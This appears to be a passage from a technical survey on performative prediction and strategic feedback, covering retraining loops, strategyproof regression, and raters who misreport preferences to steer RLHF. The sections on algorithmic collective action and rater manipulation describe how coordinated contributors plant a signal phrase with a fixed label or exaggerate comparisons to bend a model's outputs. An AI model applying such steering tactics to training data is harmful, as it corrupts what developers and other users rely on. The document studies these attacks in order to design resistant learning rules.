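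That argument shows that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method and drops the assumption of continuity. The forecaster must be able to randomise, and the forecasts may influence outcomes but not people's features. Accuracy here means calibration, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance should happen, both overall and within each group on a list chosen in advance. After $n$ cases, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is the usual rate when forecasts have no influence.

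Perdomo then shows that such accuracy can be of little use. He imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50% and one point lower than any forecast above that, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, since the event happens half the time, but the squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible. Forecasting 0% or 100% makes the outcome nearly certain and reduces the squared error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

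Minimising error can also lead to bad outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges applicants more interest when it predicts a high risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. If the crowdfunding formula described those defaults, the bank would minimise its error by predicting certain default for every borrower, and 80% of them would default. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are desirable, because neither calibration nor squared error measures that. The section "Theory: forecasts from experts who care about the decision" covers a similar problem with paid forecasters whose forecasts affect the outcome.

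### When the model's influence is strong

Until recently, most guarantees of stability required the data to respond weakly and gradually to changes in the model. Real decisions often depend on a threshold. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and students graduate if and only if they get help. If the model predicts 0% for everyone, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining then changes the prediction to 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next retraining changes it back to 0%, and the cycle repeats. This example is extreme, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help.

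Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They prove that the mixture approaches stability however people respond, provided that the models come from a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the school example, the learner could forecast 0.49 for half the students and 0.50 for the rest. Half of them would then graduate, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on those data. But the forecasts are right only on average. Every student given 0.49 graduates and no student given 0.50 does, so anyone who knew this could predict each student's outcome perfectly.

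Finding the mixture may also take many deployments. The algorithm in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$ deployments, ignoring smaller factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is the permitted distance from stability. With ten parameters and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is about 46 deployments, compared with about 10,000 for the earlier method on a general convex loss. With a billion parameters, it would be billions, and Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year. Both methods need a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity, every mixture in some problems is at least a fixed distance from stability.

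*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) takes a different approach to strong influence. It assumes the average outcome is $s + bf$, where $s$ is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, $f$ is the prediction and $b$ is the strength of the model's influence. The crowdfunding example has this form, with $s = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$. Hardt's own example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. If the watch time in minutes is $2 + 1.5f$, retraining from a prediction of 2 gives 5, then 9.5, then 16.25, and the predictions keep growing.

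Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions during training, which divides each new prediction by $1 + \delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the predictions for this video converge to 4 minutes, and those for a video with half the intrinsic appeal, $s = 1$, converge to 2. Both predictions are half the actual watch times, but they rank the videos correctly. If influence varies between videos, the limit is $s/(1 + \delta - b)$ with a different $b$ for each, so a video that gains more from promotion can rank above one with more intrinsic appeal.

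Under Hardt's assumptions, three successive models are enough to measure the influence. The first crowdfunding forecasts rose by 0.15 and then by 0.075, and the ratio of the second step to the first is 0.5, the value of $b$. The website could have calculated the stable forecast, $0.3/(1-0.5) = 0.6$, without further retraining. This calculation doesn't work if the audience or its response changes between versions for other reasons.

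### Steering by the firm and by its users

A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by deploying a different predictive model. The crowdfunding website could cut the success rate by 30 percentage points by changing its forecast from 0.6 to 0, or raise it by 20 points by changing the forecast to 1. Its performative power over the success rate is therefore 0.3. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that measuring performative power could inform antitrust investigations into digital platforms.

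Users can also steer the firm's model by coordinating the data they contribute. According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), Moritz Hardt and co-authors first formalised this as algorithmic collective action. In their basic strategy, members of a collective plant a signal in their data, such as an unusual phrase, and always attach the same label to it. They want the model to give that label to any case with the signal. If the collective supplies a share $\alpha$ of the training data, its success rate $S$ satisfies

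$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, is the largest lead that any other label has over the planted one in that data. The bound applies to a classifier that gives each input its most common label in the training data, and it weakens if the classifier fits the data less exactly. The members only have to outnumber the people who happen to use the same signal, who may be very few.

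If the phrase occurs in one ordinary case in 10,000 and $\Delta = 1$, a collective that supplies 0.1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of about 90%. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary case in 100, the same guarantee requires about 9% of the data. The raters in the tax-policy example had less leverage because they could choose only the label, whereas users who write their own prompts and also rate the answers can choose both the signal and the label.

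A collective needs to know which strategy will work, and larger collectives can estimate this more accurately. Accuracy depends on the number of members, not their share of the users, so *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Rival collectives can make each other less effective. In experiments with language classification and recommendation, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a collective's effectiveness fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to almost 25% when another collective was also acting. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive bounds for several collectives that each can compute with only partial knowledge of the others.

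### Raters who adapt to the assistant they rate

An AI assistant can influence its own training data if the people who rate its answers also use it. They may get used to its style or adopt its opinions, and their ratings then train the next version. Suppose 30% of people who have never used the assistant prefer confident answers to cautious ones, and using it raises that figure by 5 percentage points for every 10% of its answers that are confident. If the developer keeps matching the share of confident answers to the raters' preferences, both end up at 60%, by the same formula as in the crowdfunding example. Judging by the ratings, the assistant would then suit its users perfectly, although half of their preference for confident answers came from using it.

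RLHF usually amplifies the raters' preferences. In the idealised solution from the first section, with the same training strength of 10, an assistant that originally gave two answers equally often ends up with odds of $(p/(1-p))^{10}$ for answer $a$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose each round of training starts again from the original model, and $p = 0.25 + 0.5\theta$, where $\theta$ is how often the current assistant gives answer $a$. If $\theta$ starts at 50%, the raters split evenly and nothing changes. If it starts at 52%, it rises to 60%, then 88%, then more than 99.9%, while if it starts at 48%, answer $a$ almost disappears.

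The raters in this example respond no more strongly than the crowdfunding backers did, but training multiplies their response by about 10 near an even split, which turns a factor of 0.5 into one of 5. The even split would be stable only at a training strength below 2, which requires a heavier penalty for drifting from the original model. Like Hardt's penalty on large predictions, this penalty would have to be strong enough to offset the feedback.

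Nobody seems to have checked whether real raters satisfy the theory's assumptions. Their response to a deployed assistant may not be small. Ghafouri and colleagues found that many raters form opinions on the spot from contextual cues, which makes some influence plausible but doesn't measure how much an assistant has. The response may not be smooth either. A rater who stops checking an assistant's answers once it has been right often enough would change abruptly, like the students at the school's cutoff.

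Convexity is also doubtful. The standard loss for fitting reward models is convex in the scores, but it isn't strongly convex because it flattens when one answer scores far above the other. It is generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which may not hold if raters remember earlier versions. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but they still assume a convex loss.

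Hardt's results on language models trained partly on generated text suggest that adding fresh human data could be a safeguard. If 10% of the training data in every round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 35% of it after ten rounds and 1% after 44. This assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and hasn't influenced the human text. Regular users of an assistant may give ratings that it has already influenced. A developer could keep a group of raters who don't use the assistant, although such people get harder to find as assistants spread. Randomly assigning raters to use it or not and comparing their choices would give a first estimate of its influence.

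## Theory: regression on labels from self-interested reporters

A learner can also try to choose a method of fitting the model that gives reporters no reason to misreport. Most of the theory of such methods concerns regression, which predicts a number. In the standard setup, the features of every case are public. Each case belongs to one reporter, who privately knows its true label and tells the learner a number. The learner fits a model to these numbers, and each reporter wants the model's prediction for their own case to be as close as possible to the true label. The learner can't check the labels and doesn't pay for them.

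Suppose a chain has three stores with floor areas of 1, 2 and 3 units that need 10, 40 and 40 boxes of a product, respectively. Head office fits a straight line to the managers' reported needs as a function of floor area, and ships each store the predicted amount. It uses the usual method, ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If all the managers report honestly, the line predicts 15, 30 and 45, which leaves the middle store 10 boxes short. If the middle store's manager reports 70 instead of 40, the line rises by 10 and that store gets the 40 boxes it needs. The other stores then get 25 and 55, and the total squared error, measured against true needs, triples from 150 to 450.

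### Why absolute error resists manipulation

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that the learner can prevent this by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead. For the three stores, that gives the line through the two outer ones, with predictions of 10, 25 and 40. The middle store is now 15 boxes short, but its manager cannot change the line by reporting a different number.

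We can picture each report as pulling the regression line towards itself. Under squared error, the pull grows with distance, so a reporter who wants a higher prediction can get one by exaggerating. Under absolute error, a report pulls equally hard at any distance, so a reporter whose true value lies above the line gains nothing by reporting a number further above it. If they report a number below the line, the pull reverses, and the prediction either stays where it is or moves further from their true value.

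The rule is also group-strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none lose. Suppose a coalition's lies changed the fit and left no member worse off. Dekel and colleagues show that a small step from the honest fit towards the new one changes the total error by the same amount on the true labels as on a suitably simplified version of the false ones. The honest fit already minimises the error on the true labels, so the step can't reduce either total. The honest fit is therefore also a best fit to the false labels. A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance then selects the same model for both sets of labels, which contradicts the assumption that the lies changed the fit.

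This proof requires a convex class of models, meaning that a blend of any two models in the class is also in it. Linear models qualify, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't. The loss function matters even more. For losses that get steeper without limit as the error grows, as squared error does, Dekel and colleagues show that every reporter whose own prediction is wrong can gain by lying, as long as some model in the class would predict their true value. Reporters can also gain by lying under some losses that get less steep as the error grows. For example, if the learner fits a single number to the values 1, 2, 4 and 6 by minimising the sum of the square roots of the errors, it gets 2. The reporter whose value is 6 can raise this to 4 by reporting 4.

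### Other rules that work

Before the work on absolute error, Perote and Perote-Pena (2003) proposed a family of rules for fitting a line to one feature, built from medians of the angles between points, in *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*. Chen and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof that these rules are strategyproof. In one of their counterexamples, a reporter whose true value is 3 gets a prediction of 1 by reporting honestly and 1.8 by reporting 1.8. They also identified members of the family that are strategyproof, including the resistant line, which statisticians already used because outliers hardly affect it.

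To fit a resistant line, the learner puts the cases with low feature values in one group and those with high values in another. It then chooses the line that has a median error of zero in each group. Two different lines cross at most once, so if false reports change the line, the new line is entirely above or below the old one in at least one group. If it is above, that group's median error can be zero only because someone whose true value was on or below the old line misreported. The new line is further from what that person wanted.

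Chen and colleagues extended this rule to any number of features, using one group for each coefficient of the model. The groups must be separated so that there is exactly one solution. The paper proves that such separation guarantees this using ideas from the ham sandwich theorem, a result about cutting several sets in half with a single plane. With two or more features, they don't know whether the learner can always form such groups with at least a fixed fraction of the reporters in each.

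They also showed what all strategyproof regression rules have in common. If the other reports stay fixed, the prediction for reporter $i$ is always

$$\hat y_i = \operatorname{median}(y_i, \ell_i, h_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the report and the limits $\ell_i$ and $h_i$ depend only on the features and on what the others report. A reporter whose true value lies between the limits gets it exactly, and anyone else gets the nearer limit. In the earlier example of raters who want 4, 5 and 9, the median rule gives the third rater limits of 4 and 5. The middle store's limits are both 25, so its manager has no influence at all.

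### Using least squares anyway

Absolute error gave the three stores a total squared error of 225, compared with 150 for least squares on honest reports. But the error would be larger than 225 if head office kept least squares and put up with lying. If managers can report anything from 0 to 100 boxes, the reports settle where no manager can do better by changing their own, with the small store reporting 0, the middle one 100 and the large one 8. Least squares then predicts 32, 36 and 40, and the total squared error is 500, more than twice the total under absolute error.

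Hossain and Shah prove that there is always exactly one such outcome for least squares and many related methods, as with the manipulated mean in the first section. When the model is a single number, the squared error of this outcome can be worse than the honest optimum by a factor that grows with the number of reporters, and when the model is a line, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

Their example has four reporters, two at the ends of a line and two near the middle, a tenth of the line's length apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, the middle pair's true values are about 45.5 and 54.5. One of them reports 100, the other reports 0, and both get exactly the prediction they want. These reports tilt the fitted line and make the squared error about 101 times what least squares would give on honest reports. The ratio is so large because the honest fit would have been almost perfect. Even after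 the lies, the end reporters' predictions are off by only about 5 points.

Simulations gave milder results. On one set of house prices, the squared error rose by 27% when a tenth of the reporters were strategic and doubled when all of them were. On synthetic data with only strategic reporters, absolute error did at least as well as every manipulable method tested. On a second set of house prices, least squares did better when few reporters were strategic. The theory also assumes that reporters know what the others will report. Hossain and Shah show that reporters who start out honest and take turns adjusting their reports may never quite reach the stable outcome, though in the simulations they did. Huang and colleagues, whose work comes next, cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under least squares than under a resistant line. "Experiments with people who gain by misreporting"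 describes that study.

### The price of strategyproofness

The price of strategyproofness is the largest factor by which a strategyproof rule's squared error can exceed that of least squares on the same honest data. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below 2 in general, and that minimizing absolute error guarantees a factor of at most $n$, the number of reporters, which is a weak bound when $n$ is large. The gap between 2 and $n$ stayed open until September 2026.

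Plain absolute error can be that bad. Suppose a chain has 100 kiosks with one shelf each and a department store with 99 shelves. The kiosks need none of a product and the department store needs 99 boxes. Head office predicts $a$ boxes per shelf. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 would add 100 to the kiosks' total error and remove 99 from the department store's, so minimizing absolute error gives $a = 0$. The squared error is then 9,801, compared with about 99 for least squares.

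Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, solve this by giving more weight to cases with high leverage. A case's leverage, $\tau_i$, is the amount by which its least-squares prediction rises when its own report rises by 1. If $X$ is the table of features, with one row $x_i^\top$ per case, then $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of

$$H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

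The three stores have leverages of 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6, which is why the middle manager had to overstate by 30 boxes to gain 10. Leverages always add up to $d$, the number of coefficients, which is 2 for a line. The rule chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\lvert y_i - x_i^\top \beta\rvert,$$

with ties broken in favour of smaller coefficients. The weights depend only on public features, so no report can affect them, and an earlier theorem of Chen and colleagues then makes the rule group-strategyproof. In the kiosk example it chooses $a = 1$, and the squared error is 100.

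Huang and colleagues prove that the squared error is never more than $d+1$ times the least-squares error, however many reporters there are. The proof starts from the list of errors that each method leaves, $r^*$ for least squares and $\hat r$ for the new rule. It splits $\hat r$ into a part that a different choice of coefficients could remove and a part that no choice could remove. The second part is $r^*$ itself, because least squares has already removed everything it can. Since the two parts are at right angles, their squared lengths add up:

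$$\|\hat r\|^2 = \|H\hat r\|^2 + \|r^*\|^2.$$

It remains to bound the removable part, $H\hat r$. Let $W(r) = \sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\lvert r_i\rvert$ be the quantity that the rule minimises. Then

$$\|H\hat r\| \;\le\; W(\hat r) \;\le\; W(r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|.$$

The first inequality holds because an error of 1 on case $i$ contributes a removable part of length $\sqrt{\tau_i}$, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The second holds because the rule minimizes $W$, and least squares was one of the options. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the leverages add up to $d$. Squaring gives $\|H\hat r\|^2 \le d\,\|r^*\|^2$, and adding the other part gives the factor $d+1$. Huang and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and one of OpenAI's GPT models derived this guarantee.

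No strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor for every set of features. The case of one coefficient shows why. Suppose two reporters with true values 0 and $t$ must share one prediction. Least squares returns $t/2$, with a total squared error of $t^2/2$. When $t = 0$, the reporters agree, so any rule with a finite guarantee must return 0. If each reporter wants to minimise their expected squared error and honesty is always best, then as $t$ rises from 0, the second reporter's expected loss grows at a rate equal to twice the average shortfall of the prediction below $t$. The change in their report has no first-order effect on this loss, because the honest report was already optimal.

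The same reasoning applies to the first reporter, for whom the prediction is too high. When the two values are $s$ apart, the shortfall and the excess add up to $s$, so the combined loss is

$$\int_0^t 2s\,ds = t^2,$$

which is twice the least-squares error. The two reporters actually pass through different pairs of values, and Huang and colleagues average over many shifted copies of the problem to make the sums match. With $d$ coefficients, $d+1$ reporters take the place of two, and the factor becomes $d+1$.

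The rule with the best worst-case factor may not be the most accurate on ordinary data. For a single number, the leverage-weighted rule is the median, which has the best possible factor of 2. But *Truthful Univariate Estimators* proves that when the data come from a symmetric distribution, other strategyproof rules estimate the population mean more accurately than the median.

### When a lottery helps

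The learner can also choose the model partly at random, so that a lie that helps in some draws hurts in others. For a single number, one such rule returns the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report the other half. Suppose the three raters want 4, 5 and 9, and the third reports 10. Half the time the rule returns the mean, which rises from 6 to 6⅓, a third of a point closer to what the third rater wants. One time in six it returns that rater's report, which is one point too high. The expected gain and loss are both a sixth of a point, so the rater gains nothing on average by lying. The rule's expected squared error is 1.5 times the least-squares error, which is lower than the median's factor of 2.

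The general version chooses about $d/2$ reporters at random, fits their reports exactly and uses least squares for whatever freedom is left. It favours sets of reporters whose features differ. Huang and colleagues show that each reporter's chance of selection then balances the influence they would have if not selected. The squared error is at most

$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1}$$

times the least-squares error in expectation, and no rule that is honest in this sense can guarantee less. With ten coefficients the factor is about 1.83, compared with 11 without the lottery.

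This result depends on how much reporters dislike large errors. The calculation for the third rater assumed that an error of 2 is twice as bad as an error of 1. If it is four times as bad, as under squared loss, then reporting 10 reduces the loss by about 1.9 when the rule uses the mean and adds only 1 when it picks the rater's report. Since the mean comes up three times as often, the rater gains by lying. No other lottery beats $d+1$ under squared loss either, by the two-reporter argument above. Huang and colleagues show that for every other power of the error, some lottery does beat $d+1$. But a learner needs to know the power to design the lottery, and it rarely does. The deterministic rule requires only that reporters prefer predictions closer to their true value.

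### What the model leaves out

The guarantees assume that reporters care only about the prediction for their own case. Suppose the manager of the small store earns a commission on the middle store's sales. Under absolute error, the line runs through the two outer stores, so this manager can raise the prediction for the middle store from 25 to 40 by reporting 40 instead of 10. Raters who want to steer an AI assistant have a similar interest in the answers that millions of other people will get.

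A reporter may also supply many labels. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number, one reporter holds the labels 1, 1 and 0, and another holds 0, 0 and 1. Minimizing absolute error produces a tie, which the tie-breaking rule settles at 0. If the first reporter changes their 0 to a 1, the result is 1, which matches two of their three true labels instead of one. Three people with one of these labels each wouldn't agree to this, because the one with the 0 would end up worse off. A person who controls several rating accounts can accept that loss, so group-strategyproofness doesn't protect against them.

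One remedy is to replace each reporter's labels with the predictions of the model that fits them best, and then fit a common model to those predictions. Dekel and colleagues prove that, for a single number or a line through the origin, this is group-strategyproof and the total absolute error is at most three times the minimum. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a smaller factor. The remedy fails for lines that need not pass through the origin, where a reporter with only two labels can gain by changing one. Charging each reporter the chosen model's error on everyone else's labels would be strategyproof for any loss function, but coalitions can manipulate those payments, and many online platforms have no practical way to collect them.

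Coalitions can defeat other rules that are safe against individuals. Chen and colleagues describe a rule for two reporters that gives each the value the other reported. Neither can affect their own prediction by lying, but if they agree to each report the value the other wants, both get what they want. The proof that the lotteries keep reporters honest also covers only reporters who act alone.

The size of the model also limits the guarantees. A developer might train a grader by fitting a linear model to raters' scores, using 4,000 features that a language model computes for each answer. The deterministic rule would guarantee only that the squared error is at most 4,001 times the least-squares error. The lottery would keep the factor below 2, but it would fit about 2,000 individual scores exactly, including any careless mistakes. If the developer also trained the network that computes the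 features, the class of models would no longer be convex, so none of these proofs would apply.

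## Theory: preference feedback from raters who want to steer the model

The strategyproof regression rules don't cover raters who want to steer the answers that an AI assistant gives to everybody. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem with a model of $k$ raters who each compare $n$ pairs of answers. Every answer $a$ to a prompt $s$ has $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, such as its accuracy and length, and rater $i$ has private weights $\theta_i^*$ for how much they value each feature. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing answers. Its value to rater $i$ and its average welfare are

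$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\theta_i^{*\top}\phi(s,\pi(s))\big], \qquad W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi).$$

The learner's goal is to find the policy with the highest $W$, but it receives only the comparisons. A rater lies by choosing between answers according to weights other than their own.

One of the paper's examples has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. One rater values only detail, with weights $(1,0)$, and the other values only warmth, with weights $(0,1)$. Answer $a$ has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and answer $b$ has $(\tfrac34,0)$. If both raters are honest, a learner that maximises average welfare picks $a$, which scores 1/2 against 3/8 for $b$. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth and reports $(1,-1)$, the score of $a$ drops to 1/4 and the learner picks $b$. The first rater's own utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and true average welfare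 falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The lie would be hard to spot in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rater picks $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time when honest and 68% of the time when lying, but someone who sincerely disliked warmth would also pick $b$ 68% of the time.

One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters value only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh values only mentions of a certain company, also with a weight of 1. Answer $a$ has one point of accuracy. Answer $b$ has a hundredth of a point of company mentions and one point of emojis, which nobody values. The honest totals are 10 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$. If the eleventh rater claims a weight of 11 for emojis, $b$ wins by 11 to 10, and the group gets a true value of 0.01 instead of 10, all of it going to the liar. To make this claim, the rater only has to pick the answer with more emojis practically every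 time, because the learner infers a stronger preference from more consistent choices.

Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't solve the problem. MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed for raters with diverse preferences, picks the policy that gives the worst-off rater the most. Suppose the second rater now values detail and warmth at 1/2 each. If both raters report honestly, the method again selects $a$, which gives each of them 1/2, whereas $b$ would give the second rater only 3/8. If the first rater instead reports $(1,-1)$, $a$ appears to give that rater 0, and the method switches to $b$.

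### Ordinary RLHF as an election

The methods above estimate each rater's weights separately. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Under a Borda count, voters can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below a candidate they like less. Suppose three raters rank the answers $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst and two rank them $b$, $a$, $c$, so all five put $c$ last. For each answer, the table gives the share of its comparisons with the other two that it wins.

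| Answer | Everyone honest | Supporters of $b$ place $a$ last | Both camps place their rival last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| $b$ | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| $c$ | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The two supporters of $b$ can make it win by choosing $c$ over $a$ whenever they see that pair. If the other camp likewise chooses $c$ over $b$, then $a$ wins again, but $c$, which everyone considered bad, now ranks above $b$.

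Even fair-minded raters may be tempted to do this, because a Borda count largely ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose raters are mostly from high-income families. Most of these raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of raters lose one point from seeing the information and 20% gain 50 points, including it is worth 9.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons with leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value from data showing only which of two answers each rater prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that raters choose less consistently when they care less, but that assumption also lets the emoji rater exaggerate.

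### The cost of full strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. With ten raters, that is 10%. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which concerns voting rules that don't use chance. If such a rule can produce at least three different winners and no voter can gain by lying, then one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

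The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt and has its own feature, so raters can value it independently of the others. Each rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the others at almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method then also works as a strategyproof voting rule.

Suppose this method always achieved more than $1/k$ of the best welfare. Then it couldn't have a dictator. If a dictator ranked $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while everyone else ranked $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last, the method would choose $a_1$, with a total value of 1, over $a_2$, with a total value of almost $k$. The method also couldn't be limited to two possible winners, because with four or more answers all the raters might prefer two others. It would therefore be a strategyproof rule with at least three possible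 winners and no dictator, which the theorem rules out.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. Another theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that never choose outside a fixed pair. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. A dictator chosen at random picks their favourite, for a total of 1, while the shared second choice would have given 4.95. When there are many possible compromises, the rules limited to a pair rarely help, because the right compromise is unlikely to be in the pair.

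If no rater values any answer below zero, a random dictator achieves on average at least $1/k$ of the best possible total value to the group. Each of the $k$ raters has at least a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite answer, and no policy can give the group more than the sum of what each rater's favourite is worth to them.

### Voting between two answers

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes. In a majority vote between two answers, voting for the one you like less can only help it win. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues build on this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) by treating deployment as a long series of choices between two answers. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each choice by a vote in which extra support never counts against an answer. Only the direction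 of a preference matters in such a vote, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

One such method is to draw a rater at random for each question and follow their choice. The developer doesn't have to run this lottery, because a single model that varies its answers can give every rater the same expected benefit as the lottery would, or as close to it as desired.

In this setting, ordinary RLHF is equivalent to following a randomly chosen rater, so it is strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer. The Borda example gives a different result because it makes different assumptions about what the assistant does with its scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the assistant faces the same mix of questions as the raters did and gives each answer with its fitted probability. Choosing $c$ over $a$ then makes the assistant give $c$ more often, which the supporters of $b$ don't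 want. If the assistant instead always gives the top-scoring answer, $b$'s supporters can choose $c$ over $a$ to lower $a$'s score without ever having to read $c$. Real RLHF is somewhere in between because its last stage amplifies small differences in score.

Noise also brings back the incentive to lie. The rater who values only detail picks $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time when honest. If they picked $b$ every time, the assistant would give $b$ more often.

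Ignoring strength of feeling can lower total welfare here too. Suppose nine raters prefer one answer by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers the other by 11 points. Compared with tossing a coin, always giving the second answer adds 1 point to the total, while following a randomly chosen rater (a random dictator) loses 0.8 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin toss, and they prove that a random dictator can do arbitrarily badly by this measure. If each rater instead gets zero from the answer they like less, the random dictator has an expected total of 9.2 out of a possible 11. The guarantee of $1/k$ therefore depends on which outcome counts as zero.

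### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose an algorithm that gives up a little strategyproofness and achieves much better welfare under extra assumptions. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. Take each rater's comparisons separately and find the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make that rater's choices most probable.
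2. Around each estimate, draw a region $C_i$ containing all the weights that the data leave plausible. Its radius is roughly $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error, so it shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons. It is wider in directions that the comparisons rarely tested.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
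4. Score each policy by its value under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Without estimation error, this reduces to choosing the best policy for the median weights. In the example of detail and warmth, suppose a third rater gives each feature a weight of 1/2. If all three raters report honestly, the medians are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so $a$ is chosen. If the first rater instead reports $-1$ for warmth rather than 0, the median for warmth is still 1/2 and the choice doesn't change.

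With finite data, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. A small gain remains possible because estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign, and a lie might happen to correct this. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

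The bound on lost welfare has two terms:

$$\text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{constant} \times k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters, so each rater has to make more comparisons to keep it small. With 100 raters and ten features, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ falls to 1 only when each rater has made 100,000 comparisons. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take about 208 working days. The algorithm may do better than this upper bound, but the bound guarantees little for a realistic amount of data.

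Another problem with the first term is that it relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching their average as the pool grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that this holds for a wide class of distributions, but it fails when opinions are skewed. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of $-1$ and 40% give it $+3$, the average is 0.6 and the median is $-1$, however many raters there are. The algorithm would then remove a feature that raises average welfare, as in the Pell Grant example.

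### Trade-offs and coverage

The guarantees also require that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. This means the assistant must be able to combine any achievable level of one feature with any achievable level of the others. For example, if it can be very cautious and can be very helpful, it must be able to be both at once.

When the feasible set is a box, meaning each feature can vary independently within its own range, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Each feature is then decided by a separate vote between more and less, so a rater who wants more of a feature can't gain by asking for less.

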